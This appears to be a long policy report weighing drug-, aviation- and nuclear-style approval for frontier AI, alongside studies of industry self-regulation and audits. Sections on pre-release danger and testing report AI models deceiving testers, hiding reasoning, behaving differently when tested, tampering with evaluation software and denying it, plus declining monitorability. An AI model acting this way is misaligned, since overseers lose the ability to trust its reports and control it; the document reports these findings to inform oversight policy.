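| Deliberate misuse | Mostly under separate laws | Mostly under separate security rules | Mock attacks test the guards | A main source of risk |
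| Time for review | 6 to 10 months | Years | Years | Months until the next model |

### A product without one purpose or a fixed design

A frontier model has no single intended use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra handles ordinary office work, and it also completed the British government's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. A regulator would have to weigh the benefits to programmers, pupils and scientists against the harm from hackers. It could approve only certain uses, as regulators do for drugs, but those limits would be harder to enforce because doctors and pharmacists control patients' access to drugs, while anyone with an account can type any request into a model.

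Some dangers of frontier models become known only after release, which Anderljung and colleagues called the unexpected capabilities problem. In August 2026, CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reported that two popular models had invented identities during British government tests and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code, behavior the testers had never seen before. Drugs can also have rare side effects that are discovered late, but one patient's side effect doesn't make it more common in others, whereas a user who discovers how to get dangerous help from a model can post the method online.

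The product also changes after approval. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a major update to its R1 model only months after the original, bringing it close to the best closed models again. A model can also become more capable with its weights unchanged, if it is given tools, memory or more computing power when it runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations but might need only 10²⁴, below even the European threshold, if the model makes up the difference with more computation when it answers.

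Requiring a new approval for every change would be unworkable, since developers adjust their products constantly. The nuclear rule is a better template, because it lets operators make minor changes without approval but requires the regulator to review riskier ones. Larkfield could fix a typo in its app without approval, but giving its model unsupervised internet access would reopen the review. The hard cases would be changes whose effect on risk nobody can measure well. Developers would be tempted to classify these as minor, as Boeing's treatment of MCAS suggests.

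### Copies that nobody can recall

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, whereas a second airliner costs nearly as much to build as the first. By July 2025 Hugging Face, the main website for open models, hosted more than 200,000 models that generate text, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Cheap copying also makes theft more serious. Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights gets the result of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and can use the model without the developer's safeguards.

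When a developer publishes a model's weights, no one has to steal them to get a copy. In 2025 Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. If a serious danger had emerged the next day, neither Meta nor a regulator could have recalled them. Licence terms are a weak substitute for a recall. Meta's ban on military use reportedly did not stop Chinese military researchers from using its earlier models. Özcan and colleagues point out that users who adapt a model for harmless purposes can accidentally weaken its safeguards, and that standard tests often miss this.

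No agency can recall a published drug formula either. But a formula is of little use without a laboratory or factory, while people can run many open models on hardware they already own.

Özcan and colleagues propose using the evidence on each model's safety to decide how openly to release it, with restricted access for the riskier ones. The case for requiring approval before release is strongest for open models, because no later penalty can undo a mistake. Requiring it here would also do the most harm to researchers and small firms, which gain most from open models. It would work only if developers in other countries held back comparable models, because, as Özcan and colleagues note, one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly.

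### Danger before release and from users

An AI model can do harm before its release, whereas an unreleased drug stored in a laboratory can hurt very few people. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Axios about internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reported that some of these models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations, and that testers had sometimes been unable to control them. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A rule that applies only at launch could even cause harm if a developer responded by keeping its most dangerous model in-house and using it there.

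The older regimes do act earlier than this. A drug company needs permission to begin human trials, and a utility needs permission to build a reactor. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar approval step for AI. Before a large training run, the developer would have to describe the model, estimate how its capabilities would grow and show that it could protect the weights from theft. Lorica thinks requiring tests before a company uses an internal model to develop the next one is practical in principle, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether the model had met them.

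Testing can itself be dangerous. After the incident with the false identities, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that ran the tests, suspended its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations. It had given the models internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute has since tightened that access, added live monitoring, and resumed most of the work around the start of October. An agency that orders dangerous tests therefore needs secure facilities as well as good testers.

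Users can also deliberately misuse a model. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people in northern Yemen had tried to use Claude for work on advanced missiles. Prasad writes in *AI Is Advancing Fast, But Can Humans Still Control It?* that there was no evidence of a working weapon, but that the users had already built a simulation toolkit that ran offline. Closing their accounts could not stop them from using it.

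Drug reviewers mostly judge what a medicine does to people who take it as directed, while other laws deal with traffickers. Nuclear regulation is a more useful model. The NRC specifies the kind of armed attack that plants must be able to repel, and sends mock attackers to test the guards at least every three years. An AI regulator could likewise specify an attacker, such as a skilled criminal with a month and $100,000 to spend, and hire people to act as that attacker. Larkfield's safeguards would then have to stop the specified attacker, which is easier to test than whether they are "adequate".

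Finally, regulators have little time to review a frontier model before the next one arrives. OpenAI began supplying GPT-5.6 to a limited group of companies in June 2026 and had moved on to GPT-6 Astra by the autumn. A ten-month review, like those for drugs, would have taken longer than the time between the two models.

### Why a passed test proves little

Suppose Larkfield repairs its safeguards, and its testers then make 3,000 attempts to get attack code and fail every time. If those attempts were a random sample of what users would type, Larkfield could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 1 in 1,000. Drug trials support conclusions of this kind, but attackers search for wording that works instead of typing at random, and one method the testers missed could succeed thousands of times. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes 1.8 million attempts to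 break the safeguards of 22 models. The attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful responses, and no model withstood them all.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, as The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* noted in March 2026. OpenAI gave the same warning in December, adding that stronger models notice signs of an artificial setting and adapt to what they think the developers expect. But in an OpenAI study mentioned by RBC-Ukraine, models that thought more about how they were being judged followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

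AI models can behave differently when they are being tested, a problem car regulators have also faced. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. Researchers exposed the gap by measuring exhaust on the road, and the European Union later made road tests compulsory. Someone at Volkswagen had to write that software, but a model can learn in training to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. The remedy is similar, and OpenAI now combines fixed tests with observation of models at work and with AI agents that search for misbehaviour.

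Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five cheated in some of them, for instance by looking up answers or tampering with the test software. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that, when asked, the models admitted it less than half the time. Stronger models did not cheat more than weaker ones, so AISI thinks the cheating comes from how developers train the models.

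Watching a model in use also has limits. Developers often have a second AI model monitor the first by reading its actions and written reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the technical paper behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the decline came faster than they had expected.

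Test results are therefore better evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model helps testers attack a hospital, the regulator has a solid reason to delay its release, but the regulator learns much less if the model refuses. A rule requiring developers to test models, report failures and fix them can work with today's methods, but those methods can't show enough to justify certifying a model as safe.

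### What makes frontier models easier to control

An AI regulator would have an easier job than the FDA in some respects. It would supervise a handful of developers rather than a whole pharmaceutical industry, and frontier training depends on large clusters of advanced chips, which are scarce and hard to hide. In their write-up of expert workshops held in 2023, Toner and Fist suggested that the companies that rent out such clusters could identify their largest customers and help officials find models that should be registered. They also warned that strict rules would encourage evasion. American banks, for example, have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their payments to stay below that amount.

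Hosted models leave a record of use, so an AI developer can search its logs for every customer who used a newly discovered method of attack, whereas an aircraft inspector has to reconstruct a flight from the wreckage and the recorders. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models in use and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial service. These are one researcher's ratings, although a second person who checked seven agreed exactly on five. Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against a hostile state that runs the model itself. Searching logs also intrudes more on the privacy of innocent users than inspecting a training run does.

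The biggest advantage of hosted models over drugs and aircraft is that a developer can switch them off for everyone within hours, as the suspension of two models in June 2026 suggests. By contrast, FDA inspectors had to track down bottles of poisonous medicine around the country in 1937, and the grounding of the 737 MAX left airlines without the plane for 20 months. A regulator can therefore accept more uncertainty about a hosted model than about a new drug if the harm would build up slowly enough for somebody to notice. It needs more certainty about open weights or a model that could cause a catastrophe on its first day.

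### An FDA for AI

*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by the FDA historian Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, examined approval in the strict sense, where a company must run prescribed experiments and cannot sell the product until a government agency accepts the results. They doubted that simply copying the drug system would work for frontier AI, because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, and responsibility is spread among the companies that build, adapt and use a model. But they thought better tests and experience with lighter rules could make approval more workable.

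*Certified Safe* is more optimistic and models its plan mainly on the FAA. During training, the regulator and the developer would together draw up a list of requirements, with an experiment for each. After a successful review, the developer would receive a document stating how it could deploy the model and what safeguards it had to maintain. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for them, and that a developer might secretly use a model before approval.

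Critics first object to the cost and delay of approval. Hinton estimates that winning FDA approval takes about $1 billion, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, and calls a similar process the least that AI should have. That is more than Larkfield's yearly revenue but only about 6% of what Anthropic took in during one quarter of 2026. An analyst interviewed in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟* says that a drug takes ten years to reach patients while a model is out of date in six months, so approval would deliver obsolete technology and leave the market to a few rich companies. The analyst prefers compulsory insurance.

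This is a good argument against ten-year trials, but few people propose them for AI. Much of the time and money in drug development goes on studying patients, whereas testers can run thousands of trials on a model in days. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggests a review of up to 30 days, about a sixth of a six-month product life. Under the plan described in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, a standards body funded by the industry and backed by the government would run the tests. Testing would be voluntary at first, but passing would become compulsory once the tests had proved reliable. Start-ups would be exempt, which partly addresses the worry about concentration.

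Deciding what a model would have to do to pass is a harder problem. Toner and Fist judged in 2023 that compulsory tests were premature because experts had not agreed on which tests to use. Three years later, Dean Ball made a similar complaint about the federal government's testing programme in his Hyperdimensional essay *What Should Be Done*. In his view, the officially voluntary programme had become a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials who ran it. He predicted that they would keep refusing releases until they had a standard.

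The burden of proof matters most when so little is known. *Certified Safe* argues that an agency with the power to recall a model effectively controls its release. But to recall a model, the agency has to show that it is dangerous, while under an approval system the developer has to show that it is safe. If tests can't settle the question, a recall system leaves the model on the market and an approval system keeps it off. Putting the burden on the developer makes sense for open-weight models and for the most catastrophic risks. For a hosted model whose likely harms are limited and visible, the power to withdraw it quickly provides most of the same protection with fewer drawbacks.

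A regulator also needs experts and independence. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that a review with no consequences is not real oversight. The European Commission has tried to get the expertise it needs by hiring outside specialists, including the evaluator METR. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. Outside auditors can be easier to recruit and harder for a president to command, but they need legal access to the companies.

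In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models from within the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six there for four months. OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it can redact confidential evidence. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. The assessors work for outside bodies, unlike the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, but they are there temporarily and by the company's consent, unlike the NRC's resident inspectors.

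The most useful parts of the older regimes are therefore their working methods. An AI regulator could adopt aviation's practice of agreeing on tests before anyone sees the results, which would stop Larkfield from raising its limit on successful attacks after a bad score. It could also adopt nuclear regulation's permanent inspectors, mock attacks and rule for deciding which changes need a new review. A body like INPO could spread good practice among developers if a regulator backed it, though rivals would have to share safety problems without sharing commercial secrets. The drug system's single verdict that a product's benefits outweigh its harms is the part of that system least suited to AI, because a frontier model has too many uses and changes too quickly for one verdict to stay valid.

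## Statistical studies of regulation and self-regulation in other industries

A government regulator backed the nuclear industry's self-inspection body, but no regulator enforced Responsible Care, the programme that the American chemical industry began in October 1989. American factories must report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, so economists could later check whether member companies' factories became cleaner than the rest.

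Such studies have to separate the effect of a rule from other influences. Companies that join a programme differ from those that stay out, and many other things change in the year a law takes effect. Nobody assigned these companies to rules at random, as in a drug trial, so the reliability of each result depends on how good a comparison group the researchers could find.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry began regulating itself because the public had turned against it. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association responded by making all its members adopt a code of more than 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the companies set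 their own targets and assessed their own progress. AI developers similarly choose the thresholds in their safety frameworks. The trade association could expel a company but never had, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox followed about 3,600 factories from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of its size and line of business. Larger, better-known and more polluting companies were more likely to join, and members then reduced their pollution more slowly than other companies. From 1990, non-members' yearly cuts in emissions were about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' were about 2 points larger.

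Members may have been slower because their factories were harder to clean. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself, before and after it joined or left, which removes the effect of any difference between companies that stays constant over time. Companies still seemed to do worse as members, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so this comparison relied on little data. Overall, King and Lenox found no sign that the programme reduced members' pollution and only weak evidence that it increased it.

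Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a different method on 3,278 factories between 1988 and 2001. They looked for companies that had joined the chemical industry's Responsible Care program for reasons unrelated to the factory being measured. For example, if local pressure forces a company to clean up its New Jersey factory, joining then costs the company less, and when it joins, its Louisiana factory becomes a member too. If pollution in Louisiana then changes, membership is a more likely cause than anything about the Louisiana factory itself. They found that membership raised a factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, equivalent to about four years of reductions at the average rate of 4% a year.

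The method assumes that the company doesn't use what it learns in New Jersey to reduce pollution in Louisiana. If it does, the estimate would make the programme look better than it was. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger with fewer factories, mostly found increases in pollution too small to distinguish from zero. Even in that version, the most favourable end of the main range was a cut of only 2%.

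King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen". If good and bad companies belong to the same programme, outsiders find it harder to identify the bad ones, which then face less pressure to improve. This could also explain why non-members improved faster, since campaigners and officials had more reason to watch them. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

Responsible Care did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 factories a year, a 69% reduction. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of only 0.66. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but both estimates show a reduction in accidents.

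The difference probably arises because an explosion wrecks the company's own factory and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, self-governance in AI should work best for failures that hurt the developer or its customers, and worst for those that hurt outsiders, such as the patients in Larkfield's case.

### When companies keep their promises

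In 2005, Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for all participants, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King concluded that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

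Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied how regulators affect whether companies keep promises to police themselves. They used records from 1993 to 2003 of American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act, and compared plants that had made this promise under different degrees of government scrutiny. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with a poor record of compliance were less likely to keep it.

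These findings are consistent if close inspection makes it hard for companies to fake self-regulation, while a direct threat leads some to promise it only to make the threat go away. But regulators choose which plants to inspect, and companies choose whether to make a promise, so differences between plants may explain part of the pattern. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace deterrent enforcement.

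The White House accord meets one of their two conditions, since the companies signed it without an explicit threat of penalties. It fails the other because it provides for no government inspection. California can fine companies for breaking their frameworks, a sanction that Responsible Care lacked, but the state's law sets up no routine inspections either, so someone has to discover a breach before the state can impose a fine.

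Short and Toffel's result about companies with poor compliance records also counts against self-governance. The companies that most need to improve are the least likely to do so voluntarily, and in AI one careless developer could cause a disaster.

### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The best-known estimate of a technology law's negative effects is for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The law restricts what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. It found that about a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and that the rate of new app releases fell by 47%.

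The departures probably mattered less to users than the missing arrivals, because developers mostly abandon apps that few people use. The harm from the missing arrivals depends on how well developers can predict which apps will succeed. Suppose 200,000 apps arrive each quarter and 10,000 of them become popular. Halving the arrivals would remove only failures if developers knew in advance which apps would succeed, but it would also remove 5,000 popular apps if success were pure luck. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total, which is close to what pure luck would produce. They put these figures into a model of the market and estimated that users would lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps.

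The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so there were almost no unaffected apps for comparison. Janßen and colleagues mostly compare the market before and after the law and attribute the change to it. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, think the change had a different cause. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it removed outdated and copycat apps on a large scale for the first time. Its store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day almost two months before the law took effect. Apple, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law, and had lost almost as many before it.

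This is a strong objection to the figure of one-third, but a weaker one to the fall in new apps, because the number of new apps also dropped by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out cannot explain. However, the fall began after the middle of 2017, before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers anticipating the law, but by their own measures, such as web searches and posts on developers' forums, interest in the law jumped only in the quarter when it took effect. Other causes may therefore account for some of the fall.

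A survey gives more direct evidence that the law had some effect. Janßen and colleagues questioned 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business.

The losses fell mainly on small developers and on people who would have used the apps that never appeared. Apps also asked for less private information, though this partly continued an earlier trend. Janßen and colleagues did not put a value on the extra privacy, so their 32% figure reflects the losses without subtracting that benefit. An early study of an AI law could easily leave out benefits in the same way, because lost products are easier to count than attacks that never happened.

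The result is a reason for caution about AI laws that cover every company that adapts a model or builds a product on one. Like the privacy law, such laws would apply to thousands of small firms whose successes are hard to predict. The size thresholds in the American laws exempt most small firms, but those firms could still be affected if large developers pass on the cost of compliance or withdraw models that the small firms depend on.

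### French firms with 49 employees

Size thresholds in regulation can discourage companies from growing. French companies, for example, face much heavier labour regulation once they have 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this jump to measure the effect of the rules. Firms with 45 and 55 employees are otherwise much alike, so the rules are the likely explanation for any unusual pattern just below 50. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, reports that the study covered more than 150,000 firms between 1994 and 2007 and measured innovation by patent applications.

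The share of firms that innovated dropped among those just below the 50-employee threshold. That alone proves little, because unambitious firms may prefer to stay small. Aghion and colleagues therefore also examined what happened when demand for a firm's products grew for reasons outside its control. Firms normally respond by innovating more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

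In a 2021 version of the paper, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%, a loss to society equivalent to 2.2% of consumption. These figures come from an economic model fitted to the data, so they are less certain than the dip at the threshold. Most of the loss came from firms innovating less, rather than from there being fewer or smaller firms, and the loss was confined to minor improvements. If crossing the threshold costs a firm €100,000 a year, an invention that would earn it €60,000 is not worth the extra staff, but one that would earn €500,000 is.

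For AI, the equivalent of the firm with 49 employees is a company with $480 million in revenue, or a developer planning a training run just under 10²⁶ operations. The company might delay a product or sell itself to a larger one, and the developer might improve its model in ways that the threshold doesn't count. Legislators can't learn much about the leading laboratories from either reaction, since a company as large as Anthropic would be very unlikely to shrink below $500 million in yearly revenue to avoid publishing a safety framework. An AI threshold would burden the companies that might one day challenge the leaders.

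The burden of crossing a threshold also has to be large for firms to stay below it. French labour rules add a continuing cost to employing people, whereas the American state laws mostly require documents and reports. Requiring annual audits and licensed assessors would make the burden of crossing an AI threshold more like the French one.

### Faster drug review

The privacy and labour studies measure the losses from adding a rule, while a study of American drug approval measures the losses from slow approval. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to meet deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated how much sooner drugs reached patients as a result and what the earlier sales were worth to patients and companies, then converted that value into years of life.

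The study estimated a gain of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. It also estimated the harm from drugs that were submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Even on extreme assumptions, this harm was about 56,000 life-years, so the gain was at least two and a half times the loss.

The estimates of both gains and losses have weaknesses. The gains in years of life were converted from sums of money, not measured from how long patients lived, and some of the speedup might have happened without the fees. The losses include only drugs that left the market, so they miss any harm from drugs whose dangers nobody noticed.

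Opponents of AI licensing can fairly cite the study as evidence that regulatory delay also causes deaths. But the study compares fast review with slow review and doesn't test the effect of having no review. Companies still had to run trials and submit the results, and the agency became faster largely because it had more staff. An AI regulator should therefore hire enough testers before it gains the power to delay a release. If industry fees pay for those testers, as they do for drug reviewers, the agency will also depend on money from the companies it judges.

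The balance of benefits and harms would change if a single mistake could kill many people. An unsafe drug hurts patients one at a time, and doctors can notice a pattern and stop prescribing it. One AI-assisted attack that killed 10,000 people with an average of 40 years left to live would cause the loss of 400,000 life-years, more than the highest estimate of the total gained from faster drug review.

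### From thousands of firms to a handful

The chemical and nuclear programmes differed in more than their penalties. King and Lenox point out that far fewer companies ran nuclear plants, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the nuclear body twice gave the government regulator its own assessment of a plant. Frontier AI has few companies, like the nuclear industry, but they compete hard, like chemical companies. Having few companies should help self-regulation, because each developer can easily see who is not cooperating.

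However, outsiders know far less about AI developers than they did about chemical companies. A federal law made factories report their emissions whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, and without those reports King and Lenox could not have shown that the programme was not working. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable record exists for AI models, and the companies' own safety tests differ too much to serve as one. Compulsory disclosure is therefore useful even to people who favour self-governance, because without disclosure they cannot show that self-governance works.

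Even with better records, rare disasters would be hard to study statistically. The accident study implies that chemical factories would have had about four accidents per 100 plants a year without Responsible Care, which is enough for a statistical comparison across thousands of plants. But if there were five frontier developers, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year under self-governance and a 0.5% chance under regulation, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be 61% under self-governance and 78% under regulation. Because a decade without a catastrophe would be likely under either system, it would not show which was safer.

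Researchers can count smaller events instead, such as thefts of model weights, escapes from test environments and successful attempts to bypass safeguards. These are common enough to compare across companies and years, and the incident reports that some AI laws now require could supply the data. But Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents without reducing pollution, so a regime that prevents small failures in AI will not necessarily prevent large ones.

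## Controlled experiments on races, audits and inspections

In an experiment, researchers assign conditions at random, which they did not do in the studies of chemical plants, apps and French firms. There are too few frontier developers to divide into groups this way, so researchers have instead studied paid volunteers and language models playing games about AI, and factories in India and the United States.

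### A race between volunteers

Race theory predicts that developers cut safety when a rival might overtake them. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested this prediction in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, and each represented a technology company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

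Winners who had played Unsafe could lose everything they had earned in the race, while losers faced no such setback. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who played Unsafe in half of their moves under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing their earnings.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would play more safely under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one. However, among the 338 participants in the main analysis, both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. Participants' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, also did not predict who would play Unsafe.

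The payoffs help explain this. The table shows the expected points in a nine-round race (the average length under the rules) alongside what people did.

| Maximum risk | Each player if both always play Safe | Each player if both always play Unsafe | A player who makes one Unsafe move against an always-Safe rival | Observed share of Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
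| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

One Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it carries only a ninth of the maximum risk, so it is tempting even when that maximum is 90%. But if both players play Unsafe in every round, they do far worse at the two higher risk levels than if both had always played Safe. A penalty that grows with the number of shortcuts may therefore fail to stop a company from taking a single shortcut to win the race.

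The researchers added the 10% group after the first results surprised them. Its higher share of Unsafe moves is weak evidence that risk matters, because the three groups played in different months and had different mixes of participants. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. After adjustment for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, chance could explain the difference in Unsafe moves.

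The clearest pattern was imitation. For a player who would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe, the probability was about 70% when a rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both had just played Safe. That result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns after their planned tests had failed, which makes a coincidence more likely. The imitation result is still strong enough to take seriously, although it does not prove that one player's move caused the other's.

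The game had no regulator who could inspect players, fine them or block a launch, so the experiment tests a premise of the case for regulation (that competitors draw each other into carelessness) and not regulation itself. The setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and people playing for a few pounds may not behave like executives with billions at stake. The researchers say direct evidence on such races is limited and suggest testing monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns next. If companies do imitate each other, a law that only reveals a company's shortcuts could lead its rivals to copy them.

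### Language models in the regulator's chair

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) used language models instead of human participants. They gave three copies of a model the roles of user, developer and regulator. The user decided whether to trust an AI system, the developer whether to follow the safety rules, and the regulator whether to enforce them.

The instructions listed the payoffs for each combination of choices. Following the rules lowered the developer's payoff by 0.5, while breaking them under an enforcing regulator lowered it by 1.5. With a trusting user, the developer should therefore comply if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above one in three. Enforcement lowered the regulator's payoff by 0.5 in some games and 5 in others, and the researchers varied its reward for catching a violation. In some games, users could base their trust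 on the regulator's reputation.

The games produced different results with OpenAI's GPT-4o than with Mistral Large, a French model. In single-round games where trust depended on reputation, GPT-4o's simulated users tended to trust, its developers to comply and its regulators to enforce. With Mistral Large, users withheld their trust, developers broke the rules and regulators did not enforce them. In ten-round games without the reputation rule, cooperation by developers and regulators declined over time with GPT-4o, while with Mistral Large it dipped and then recovered.

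If changing the language model reverses the result, the result mostly reflects the model. Buscemi and colleagues compare switching models to recruiting a different group of people for a human experiment. They could not tell how much the models were responding to the payoffs and how much they were reproducing attitudes to regulation from their training text. The payoffs also assumed answers to much of what is in dispute, such as whether fines exceed the cost of compliance. Like Shavell's model, the game left out the staff, budget and political pressures of a real agency. The experiment is more useful as a warning to anyone planning to use language models to help draft AI rules than as evidence about regulation.

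### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Experiments on real rules give firmer results, though in other industries. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire and pay a private firm for a yearly audit. As safeguards, the regulator could ban dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

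The experiment covered 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
3. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

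The engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

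The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better firms.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the large differences between plants. Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. The size of the reduction also depends on a few very high readings under the old system, and capping them shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The evidence that plants polluted less is therefore weaker than the evidence that reports became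 more honest.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though the benefit figure depends on uncertain estimates of pollution damage. They could not separate the effects of the four changes, although reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began. They expected the changes to work best together. For example, without random assignment, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor even if a fund paid for the audits.

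### Who should choose and pay AI auditors

Under both the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose and pay its own auditor. Even under Illinois's independence rules, an auditor can hope to be hired again the next year. That hope may influence auditors more in AI than it did in Gujarat, where an audit team could take on 15 plants a year, so losing one client meant losing a fifteenth of its work. An AI auditor with five clients would lose a fifth of its work if one of them left.

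OpenAI has endorsed the Illinois act, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, and the federal bill's audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support is less convincing because both bills let OpenAI pick its own auditor.

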